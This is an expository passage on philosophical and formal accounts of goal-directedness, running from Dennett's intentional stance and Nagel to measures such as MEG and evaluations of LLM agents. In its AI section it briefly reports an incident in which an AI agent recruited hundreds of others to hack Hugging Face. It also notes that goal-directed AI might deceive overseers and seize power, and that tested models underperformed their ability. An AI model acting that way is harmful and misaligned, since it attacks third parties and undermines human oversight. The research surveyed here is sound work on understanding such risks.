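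A thermostat is a better case than the marble because it can go wrong in a way that the intentional stance lets us predict. Suppose someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a cold room. An observer who treats it as an agent will say it falsely believes the room is warm, and will correctly predict that it switches off the boiler. An engineer can get the same prediction from the wiring diagram with little more trouble, so for this device the intentional stance is only a convenience.

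Dennett is half joking when he grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. He points out that it has no concept of heat. Someone could connect the same mechanism to other parts and make it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it "believes" that something is too much this or too much that. He then imagines that its owner gives it a camera that can recognise shivering people, and some geography, so that it can conclude that a house in Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It can also choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to install the device anywhere else without reorganising it, and harder to interpret its inner states as being about anything except heat and this room. Dennett finds no point at which the device suddenly begins to represent the world. Bedau, by contrast, thinks that having a goal differs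 in kind from not having one.

Nagel's standard example, the kidneys keeping the blood at 90 per cent water, belongs near the simple end. Dennett lists kidneys among the things people can predict from the design stance. Treating them as agents that want to keep the blood at that level would add little to the prediction.

### What the Martians would miss

The lectern didn't count as goal-directed because people could already predict what it would do. That reason seems to make goals depend on ignorance, since a good enough physicist could also predict the chess computer and its human opponent. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with a story about Martians who are such good physicists that they can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They know days in advance what ink marks will appear as the closing Dow Jones average, without ever thinking of anyone as wanting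 or believing anything. By the reasoning applied to the lectern, people would seem to have no beliefs or goals from the Martians' point of view.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. They could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have dialled with his other hand or worded the order differently, and the market would have reacted the same way. Martians who don't see this have failed to understand what they predicted. Similarly, nobody understands a petrol engine without realising that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

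Dennett adds a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call, which makes it clear that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating a great many things, including how the car slows down at a junction five miles away and so avoids a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian because she knew nothing about the junction.

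The Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand, so a critic may say that they have missed a shortcut rather than a fact. But to say what all those possible cases have in common, they would have to group countless movements by their effect on the market. The resulting class would be "ways of ordering 500 shares", which is the pattern they were supposed to have missed, even if they called it something else.

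### Noisy bars and a chess player made of cells

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used six small pictures to explain when a pattern is real. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which makes five black bars. It also flipped dots at random, from 1 per cent of them in the clearest picture to half in the noisiest.

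Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A shorter message could describe the bars and then specify the exceptions. If the program flipped a fraction p of the dots, the best possible code for the exceptions takes on average

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits, and describing the bars takes a few dozen more.

| Dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
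| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody finds that description. By this test the bars are real even when a third of the dots are wrong. The same program made the last picture, but the bars aren't real there, so a pattern's history isn't enough to make it real.

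A real pattern can also contain plenty of errors. Someone who bets at even odds that each dot will follow the bars loses one bet in four on a picture with 25 per cent noise, but still makes a lot of money. Dennett thinks that descriptions of people's beliefs and desires are like this. People forget things, get tired and contradict themselves, so the descriptions sometimes fail, but predictions based on them are still far better than chance.

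Dennett's most useful example for the question about laws is the Game of Life, a simulated world invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off, with a single law. If exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next moment. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. Some small groups of cells travel across the grid, and in principle one can build a working computer from them. William Poundstone estimated that a computer able to copy itself would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across.

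Dennett supposes that this computer plays chess against itself. An observer can take the physical stance and apply the law to every cell, which gives perfect predictions but requires knowing the state of all ten trillion cells. An observer who recognises the computer can follow its program instead. An observer who knows how the cells encode the moves can look for White's best move. She needs only the position on the board, which takes fewer than 300 bits to describe (four for each of the 64 squares, and a few for things like whose turn it is). This world has no undiscovered laws, yet it contains a player trying to give checkmate.

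The example shows that the stance can reduce both the work of predicting and the information about the present that a prediction requires. It isn't needed to shorten an exact record, since the law and the first state of the grid fix the whole history. A being with unlimited time wouldn't care about the work. But if it knew only the 300 bits, it too could predict the next move only by thinking about chess.

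### The Lorenz model again

Treating Lorenz's heated fluid as an agent brings no comparable simplification, because its state is only three numbers to begin with. If we credit the fluid with a desire to stay on its butterfly-shaped attractor, we can predict that it will return after a push. But we could name that desire only after running the equations, so we have tailored it to the behaviour, as Dennett did for the lectern. The desire also doesn't help us predict which wing of the attractor the fluid will be on tomorrow.

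Attributing to the fluid a desire for steady convection gives more definite predictions, but at ρ = 28 they are false because the fluid spirals away from both steady states. At ρ = 14 the fluid settles into one of them, and the same desire predicts its behavior about as well as a wish to be at the bottom predicts the marble's. So the two cases differ slightly under the intentional stance but not under Nagel's independence condition.

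The attractor contains a real pattern by the test of shorter descriptions. Y and Z nearly determine X on the attractor, so a record of a long run needs little more than two numbers for each moment instead of three. But this description works without mentioning any belief or desire, so the pattern isn't that of an agent.

The intentional stance also doesn't help predict the fluid where the equations stop being useful. The prediction about Mrs Gardner's dinner still holds if there is a traffic jam, because the driver can take another road or leave the shop sooner. But a small disturbance to the fluid's motion along its attractor grows until the forecast is wrong, and nothing in the fluid corrects it.

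### What a law does to a goal

Nagel and Dennett both judged systems by their behaviour and saw no need to examine their inner workings first. They disagree about how a law of nature can affect whether a system has a goal, but the Game of Life doesn't show this disagreement. Its law relates one moment to the next, so it allows every combination of cell states at a single moment and doesn't affect Nagel's condition.

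Nagel and Dennett disagree about the imaginary universe where a turning engine makes nearby arms spread by a law of nature. Nagel conceded that such a law would remove the goal, but on Dennett's criterion it makes no difference. If we treat the engine as an agent that wants to run at a certain speed, we can predict what the valve will do just as well as we could when a belt joined the parts, though this is a modest success because a governor is about as simple as a thermostat. Similarly, under Nagel's wording, the cylinder of air stopped being goal-directed when Boyle published his law in 1662. Under Dennett's criterion, it barely qualifies as goal-directed, and the law's publication didn't change that.

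Discoveries can still change Dennett's verdict by showing that a prediction fails. People who took the *Portia* spider for a planner expected it to choose its detour by working out where the prey was. Once experimenters know that it follows horizontal lines, they can presumably lay out lines that lead it the wrong way, which wouldn't fool a planner. Dennett would then stop counting the spider as a planner because the prediction failed, not because the spider has a mechanism, since planners have mechanisms too.

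The stance does rely on generalisations, such as that agents do what they believe will get them what they want. These are lawlike without being laws of nature, and they allow exceptions, which helps the stance handle the counterexamples to Nagel's translations. If a cat loses interest in a mouse when its owner offers salmon, the claim that it would chase any mouse that appeared is false, but an observer who treats the cat as an agent and knows how much it likes salmon hasn't been proved wrong.

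Dennett accepts that some questions raised by the problem of multiple goals have no answer. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree but occasionally predict different choices, and in the long run they are equally accurate. Each man attributes his own errors to noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real desires. Similarly, if "it wants milk" and "it wants a cuddle" predict a baby's crying equally well, there may be no fact about which one the baby wants. Tugby would find this hard to accept, but it doesn't make goals unreal. Both accounts of Ella still predict her choices far better than chance, and that success doesn't depend on which account either man chose.

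### Does the stance depend on human interest?

Bedau's objections to the view that goals depend on human interest may seem to count against Dennett too. Bedau argues that undiscovered species have goals that interest nobody, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. Bedau adds that if goals depended on interest, there would have been no goal-directed systems without human beings.

None of these arguments refutes Dennett's view as he stated it. He wrote that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about its success are "perfectly objective". Treating an undiscovered deep-sea animal as an agent would predict its behaviour even if nobody ever tries, and caring about a marble doesn't make it any more predictable.

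An observer's interests do play a part in choosing among patterns. Dennett says that one observer may prefer a rough description that is easy to use and another a more accurate one that takes more work, and he thinks neither need be wrong. This doesn't make goals depend on the observer, as long as both patterns exist. But if "efficient" meant "easy for human beings", creatures with different brains might find different goals in the same animal, and the animal's goals would then depend on who was observing it.

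Millhouse (2021) considers it unclear how realist Dennett's account is and proposes a stronger test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short computer program can interpret it. This would exclude some contrived interpretations. Somebody could pair the successive states of a waterfall with the moves of a chess game, but the list of pairings would be about as long as the game itself. By contrast, in the Game of Life, one compact code translates groups of cells into chess moves across many games.

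The intentional stance and Bedau's own theory also differ on whether the walking machine still has a goal after everyone who had a use for it has died. On Dennett's view, the machine keeps whatever goal it had, because its corrections are as predictable as before.

### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha raises a broader doubt about whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members have something scientifically important in common. He points to the variety of the examples, the human habit of seeing purposes everywhere, and the way biologists talk. Biologists use the word "function" all the time, but outside neuroscience and psychology they seldom call anything "goal-directed". He concludes that goal-directedness is objective only if these processes share something in their internal mechanism, such as an inner representation of the goal, and that otherwise people are projecting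 goals onto nature.

Dennett would reject that condition. The different ways of ordering 500 shares have no common mechanism, but anyone who wants to understand the market has to recognise them as a class. He also reverses the order of explanation. Once the stance works on a system, we interpret some of its inner states as representations because of how they help guide its behaviour. This only partly answers Okasha, because the stance works well on a foraging bird but adds little to the design stance for a growing tadpole. The traditional list of goal-directed processes may therefore not form a single class by Dennett's test either.

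Okasha asks whether talk of goals states a fact, expresses a bias or serves as a useful heuristic, and his answer depends on who is talking. He doubts that such talk states a fact about the traditional list as a whole. He thinks some animals probably act on states like beliefs and desires. Scrub jays, for example, put off hiding food while other birds are watching. The same kind of explanation is a bias when applied to *Portia*.

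Evolutionary biologists may say that female rats kill malformed pups because they don't want to waste resources on them, without claiming that any rat has had the thought. Okasha defends this as a heuristic with a factual basis. Most of an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single end, survival and reproduction, and a biologist who treats the organism as one agent is relying on that unity. The heuristic fails when an organism's behaviour lacks that unity. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This serves the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, while the ant's other behaviour still serves the ant, so a biologist can't understand the ant by attributing one consistent set of goals to it.

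Okasha says that treating organisms as agents captures a "real pattern in nature", which is close to Dennett's view. He reads Dennett as asking only whether the stance is heuristically useful, but Dennett also claimed that the stance is useful because the pattern is there. Okasha adds that if there were some further difference between really having goals and behaving in every way as if one had them, no experiment could detect it.

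Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, objects that the stance does not reduce agency to simpler concepts. It predicts well only if the observer already knows what goals a system is likely to have. People know this about cats and clocks, but not about a very large neural network. Dennett's own instructions support this objection, because they require the observer to work out what the system ought to believe "given its place in the world and its purpose".

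An observer who doesn't know a system's purpose can try several and keep the one that predicts best. This is practical if goals are simple, because there are far fewer simple goals than possible ways of behaving. The method avoids the circle, but Ngo is right that the stance doesn't reduce agency to anything simpler. Dennett never claimed it would, because he held that some patterns can be described only from the intentional stance. He admitted in 1981 that nobody could yet say how the machinery in a person's head makes the stance work so well. He also didn't say how to calculate how well the stance works for a given system, but researchers who study artificial agents have since tried to do so.

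## Artificial agents: measuring goal-directedness by prediction

Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence assume that future AI systems will pursue goals. A system with almost any long-term goal has reasons to acquire resources and power, and perhaps to deceive people who might stop it, whereas a pocket calculator has none. To know which systems these arguments cover, researchers need a way to tell which ones have goals. Asking the operators isn't enough, because AI systems can take up goals that no human gave them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking that company's site, and they took it up.

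Economists and computer scientists usually describe an agent as something that maximises a *utility function*, which scores every outcome by how desirable it is. But the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The function can assign 1 to the exact course of events the system brings about and 0 to all others, so even Dennett's lectern maximises one by standing still.

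A 2021 review of the literature drew out five intuitions that a definition should respect:

1. Not every utility function counts as a goal.
2. The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal predicts what it does, compared with a description of its mechanism.
3. A goal-directed system adapts when its surroundings change.
4. The more goal-directed a system is, the further ahead it looks.
5. It needs only a little ability to reach its goal, but it pursues the goal efficiently.

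Adapting to change is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence. Looking ahead matters mainly to people who work on AI risk, because deception usually benefits the deceiver only later. Kidneys don't look ahead. The review found that the intentional stance did well on prediction and adaptation but left open what a goal is and what makes one explanation better than another.

### Agents and devices

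*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior, using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each explanation as an observer watches the system's inputs and outputs. A *device* is a rule that turns past inputs and outputs directly into a probability for each possible next output. An *agent* has a utility function u and takes the best action for u, apart from occasional mistakes.

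She gives each device d a weight w(d) and each utility function a weight w(u), so that the weights within each kind add up to 1. Each account then gives the observed outputs an average probability:

M(device) = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, d)

M(agent) = Σ w(u) × P(outputs | inputs, u)

If she starts out thinking the two accounts equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

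Ideally, a device whose description takes ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simple descriptions have an advantage. For a thermostat, the mechanical rule and the goal are about equally short. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, has a policy network that responds to the position without searching ahead. Describing this network mechanically takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. So a system can count as an agent even if it only reacts.

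Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version in a small grid where four coloured balloons were the possible goals. They moved a triangle around and calculated how well each account predicted its path. The devices could respond only to the cell in front and to the triangle's last move. Each account's score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path, so lower is better.

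| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the magenta balloon, the agent account's lead of about 6.9 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. The agent account predicted this path much better than the device account did, but only if it allowed the goal to change, as it would also have to for a distracted animal.

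The method classified the random path as a device with probability 0.92, although both explanations predicted it poorly. Giving all four moves an equal chance at every step would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation. Because the method only compares the two explanations, it can assign one a high probability even when both are poor.

Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-following triangle "seems to lose its agency aspect" once a simple rule describes it, though one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. The comparison was a little unfair to the agent account, because the only goals listed were the balloons. Listing wall avoidance as well would have given that account a better chance.

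### A simple rule discovered late

An invented example shows how much a rule of this kind can change. A creature in a corridor makes ten moves, all to the left. Food lies to its left, and water, a nest and a lamp lie to its right. The observer gives each of the four things a weight of 1/4 as a possible goal. A creature that wants the food goes left with probability 0.9 at each move, and one that wants any of the others goes left with probability 0.1. The agent account gives the ten moves a probability of

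1/4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.087

because the three wrong goals add almost nothing. If the only devices she knows of are coin flips, the device account gives

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

and the agent account leads by about 89 to 1. Then a colleague points out a simple rule, "go left with probability 0.9". She gives it a weight of 1/8 and leaves 7/8 for the coin flips, so the device account now gives

1/8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 7/8 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.044

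The lead shrinks to about 2 to 1, and the probability that the creature is an agent drops from 99 per cent to 66 per cent, even though it has made the same ten moves as before. Watching it go left another thousand times would not help distinguish the rule from the goal, because both predict those moves equally well.

Moving the food would help the observer compare the accounts. Suppose she puts it to the creature's right, and the creature turns round. After two moves to the right, the odds favour the agent account by about 109 to 1. But if her colleague then proposes the rule "go towards the smell of food", which also predicts the turn, the observer's confidence in the agent account will fall again.

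A newly found rule therefore weakens the verdict, much as a newly found law does under Nagel's wording. But Nagel's condition concerns only laws of nature that link variables at a single moment, while "go left" describes what this creature does next and presumably holds because of how it is built. For Orseau and colleagues, a rule only has to be short and predict well, whatever its source.

The paper's subtitle calls the definition relative, and an observer's background knowledge affects her weights. This resembles the claim that systems are goal-directed only relative to known laws. But in the ideal version, the list contains every rule a computer could follow, so "go left" is on it from the start and nobody can discover it later. No real observer can work through that list, but she can treat her own verdict as an estimate of the one the full list would give.

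The complete list causes another problem because it includes programs that first work out the best action for some goal and then take it. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of the planning program. This fixed difference limits how far ahead the agent account can get, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well as long ones, since planning takes time. But then almost everything might look like an agent, because the agent account isn't penalised for its planning time, so they also suggest lowering the weights of the utility functions. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they make the verdict depend on how the observer penalises computation.

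### How much a goal helps

A simpler approach is to ask how much better a goal predicts a system than blind guessing does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, took it and called their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a utility function U,

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

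The sum runs over the system's decisions D. For each one, s is the information available to it and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does, and π′ is a policy that someone pursuing U might follow. The candidates for π′ are the *maximum entropy* policies: for each level of success at U, the most random policy that achieves it. This builds in as little as possible beyond the goal, and it covers clumsy pursuers as well as perfect ones. For a single decision, such a policy chooses an action with a probability proportional to

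exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain.

Take a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right with equal chance and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction from the goal also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

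Guessing at even odds gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the second mouse's score.

The score is provably zero whenever the system cannot affect the utility, so the lectern does not count as goal-directed. If the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score across a class of utility functions. Shah's difficulty returns if those functions can depend on the system's own actions, because every policy without randomness then gets the maximum score. If a system can influence next week only through tomorrow's state, it is provably at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that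 a system looks far ahead rather than caring about the nearer state for its own sake.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without falling off the cliff between them. Wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. In one experiment, the agent made non-optimal moves at a set rate.

| Rate of random moves | MEG for the real goal | MEG for the best-fitting goal |
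|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

In the other experiment, the agent always moved optimally, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the real goal was 37.8 with one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. It mostly fell as the goal got easier, because more policies reach an easier goal by accident, which makes reaching it weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if its goal included only those.

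MEG for the real goal is 37.8 when the agent is perfect but only 2.4 when it errs a tenth of the time. This drop seems too steep. A likely reason is that MEG is based on the assumption that agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these agents were as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless wrong turn.

Under MEG, the creature in the corridor scores about 0.37 per move, out of a possible 0.69, if it goes towards the food nine times out of ten. Discovering the rule "go left" doesn't change this score because MEG, unlike the Bayesian comparison, never compares the goal with a mechanical rule. The score therefore doesn't depend on what observers know, but the equilibrium problem returns. A marble in a bowl of syrup slides straight to the bottom from every side, so it could get the highest possible score if someone treated its direction of travel as a decision.

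The measure also counts only the situations that a system meets. Two policies that differ almost only in their first move may lead to different parts of the grid and so receive very different scores. Nagel's claims about what the kidneys *would* have done do not have this weakness. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under deliberate changes might separate its real goals from ones that happen to fit its behaviour.

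### Ability and effort

A system may do badly because it is incapable or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by first measuring what each model could do. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and a model using all its skill would build one 18 centimetres high. If the model builds one 17 centimetres high, it scores 2/3. A weak model can score 1 if it uses all the skill it has.

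The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. One task was to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. Another was to plan two towers as nearly equal in height as possible, given the heights of the blocks. In a harder version, the model had to build the two towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and a fifth of the replies contained stray passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these. To estimate a model's full ability, Everitt and colleagues separately tested skills such as measuring, then simulated what the model would achieve if it used them equally well in the larger task. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask in March and April 2025.

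Most of the models performed below their ability, especially where they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it still fell short of its ability.

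If the light-following machine overshoots only because it can't steer any better, its failure doesn't lower its score, which is sensible. But the experimenters choose the goal, so a low score can mean either that a model has little drive or that it is also pursuing something else. For example, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught these models to finish quickly and keep their answers short.

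### In the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good there, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. MEG gives both a score of zero, which they point out is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze.

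A score of zero seems right for the wanderer but wrong for a cat waiting at an empty mousehole. The cat scores zero however patiently it waits, because nothing it does there affects whether it catches a mouse. A modeller can include cases where a mouse does appear, but the score then depends on what the cat would do in other circumstances, with the difficulties that brings.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is the problem of multiple goals again, since a mouse's behaviour may fit wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They argue that if several descriptions predict equally well, a measurement reveals only how a system relates to the model used to observe it. The measurement can still be objective, because two people who choose the same variables and utility function will get the same MEG, but it can't by itself pick out *the* goal. *Can AI systems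 have free will?* (2026) defends the opposite view, that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

A more practical objection is that goal-directedness is hard to measure when agents react to each other. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the other is reasoning the same way. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits how well we can measure systems like the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

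Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for it to be recognisable from their weights. But sorting points is hardly a goal in the sense at issue, and they grant that the classifier may be at fault. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises when agents interact in realistic simulations.

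### Looking for the agent's map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) address the complaint that behaviour alone isn't enough to measure goal-directedness by looking inside the system for its beliefs. An agent that walks into a dead end may still be pursuing its goal if it believes there is a way through.

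In one experiment, the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares towards a marked square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97 per cent in the smallest mazes to 79 per cent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, but adding a key that opened nothing did. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves in those mazes went towards it.

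Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct the maze, square by square, from the model's internal activity. It labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

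That figure should be treated with caution, because in an open maze two of the four directions usually lead towards any given square, so even an arbitrary map would make many of the model's mistakes look like correct moves. The model's choices changed only when the experimenters altered its internal activity in every layer at once. The reconstructed map may therefore record information that the model contains but does not use to guide its steps. Okasha proposes that a goal-directed system has an inner representation of its goal, and that representation would have to help guide the system's behaviour.

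Arghal and colleagues could look for beliefs because they had set the goal themselves. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is harder outside the laboratory. People can work out what a dog believes about unattended food because they are fairly sure it wants to eat. They are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

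Other work from 2026 is closer to Dennett's view. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends describing agents in terms of goals because inferring a goal from the first half of an agent's run makes forecasts of the second half far more accurate. It makes no claim about whether agents have the mental states that such descriptions would imply in a human. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes profiling systems by abilities such as using past interactions and revising a plan, and treats low levels of these abilities as a sign that the intentional stance will predict little of a system's behavior.

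In *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026), Chiappetta and Mahari combine scores for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence in a test that draws on philosophy and American case law. They leave further validation to later work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the lowest level of purpose on their scale is for systems that represent no goal and only react. AlphaGo's policy network might well belong there, though Orseau and colleagues chose it as an example of a reactive system that strongly invites the intentional stance.
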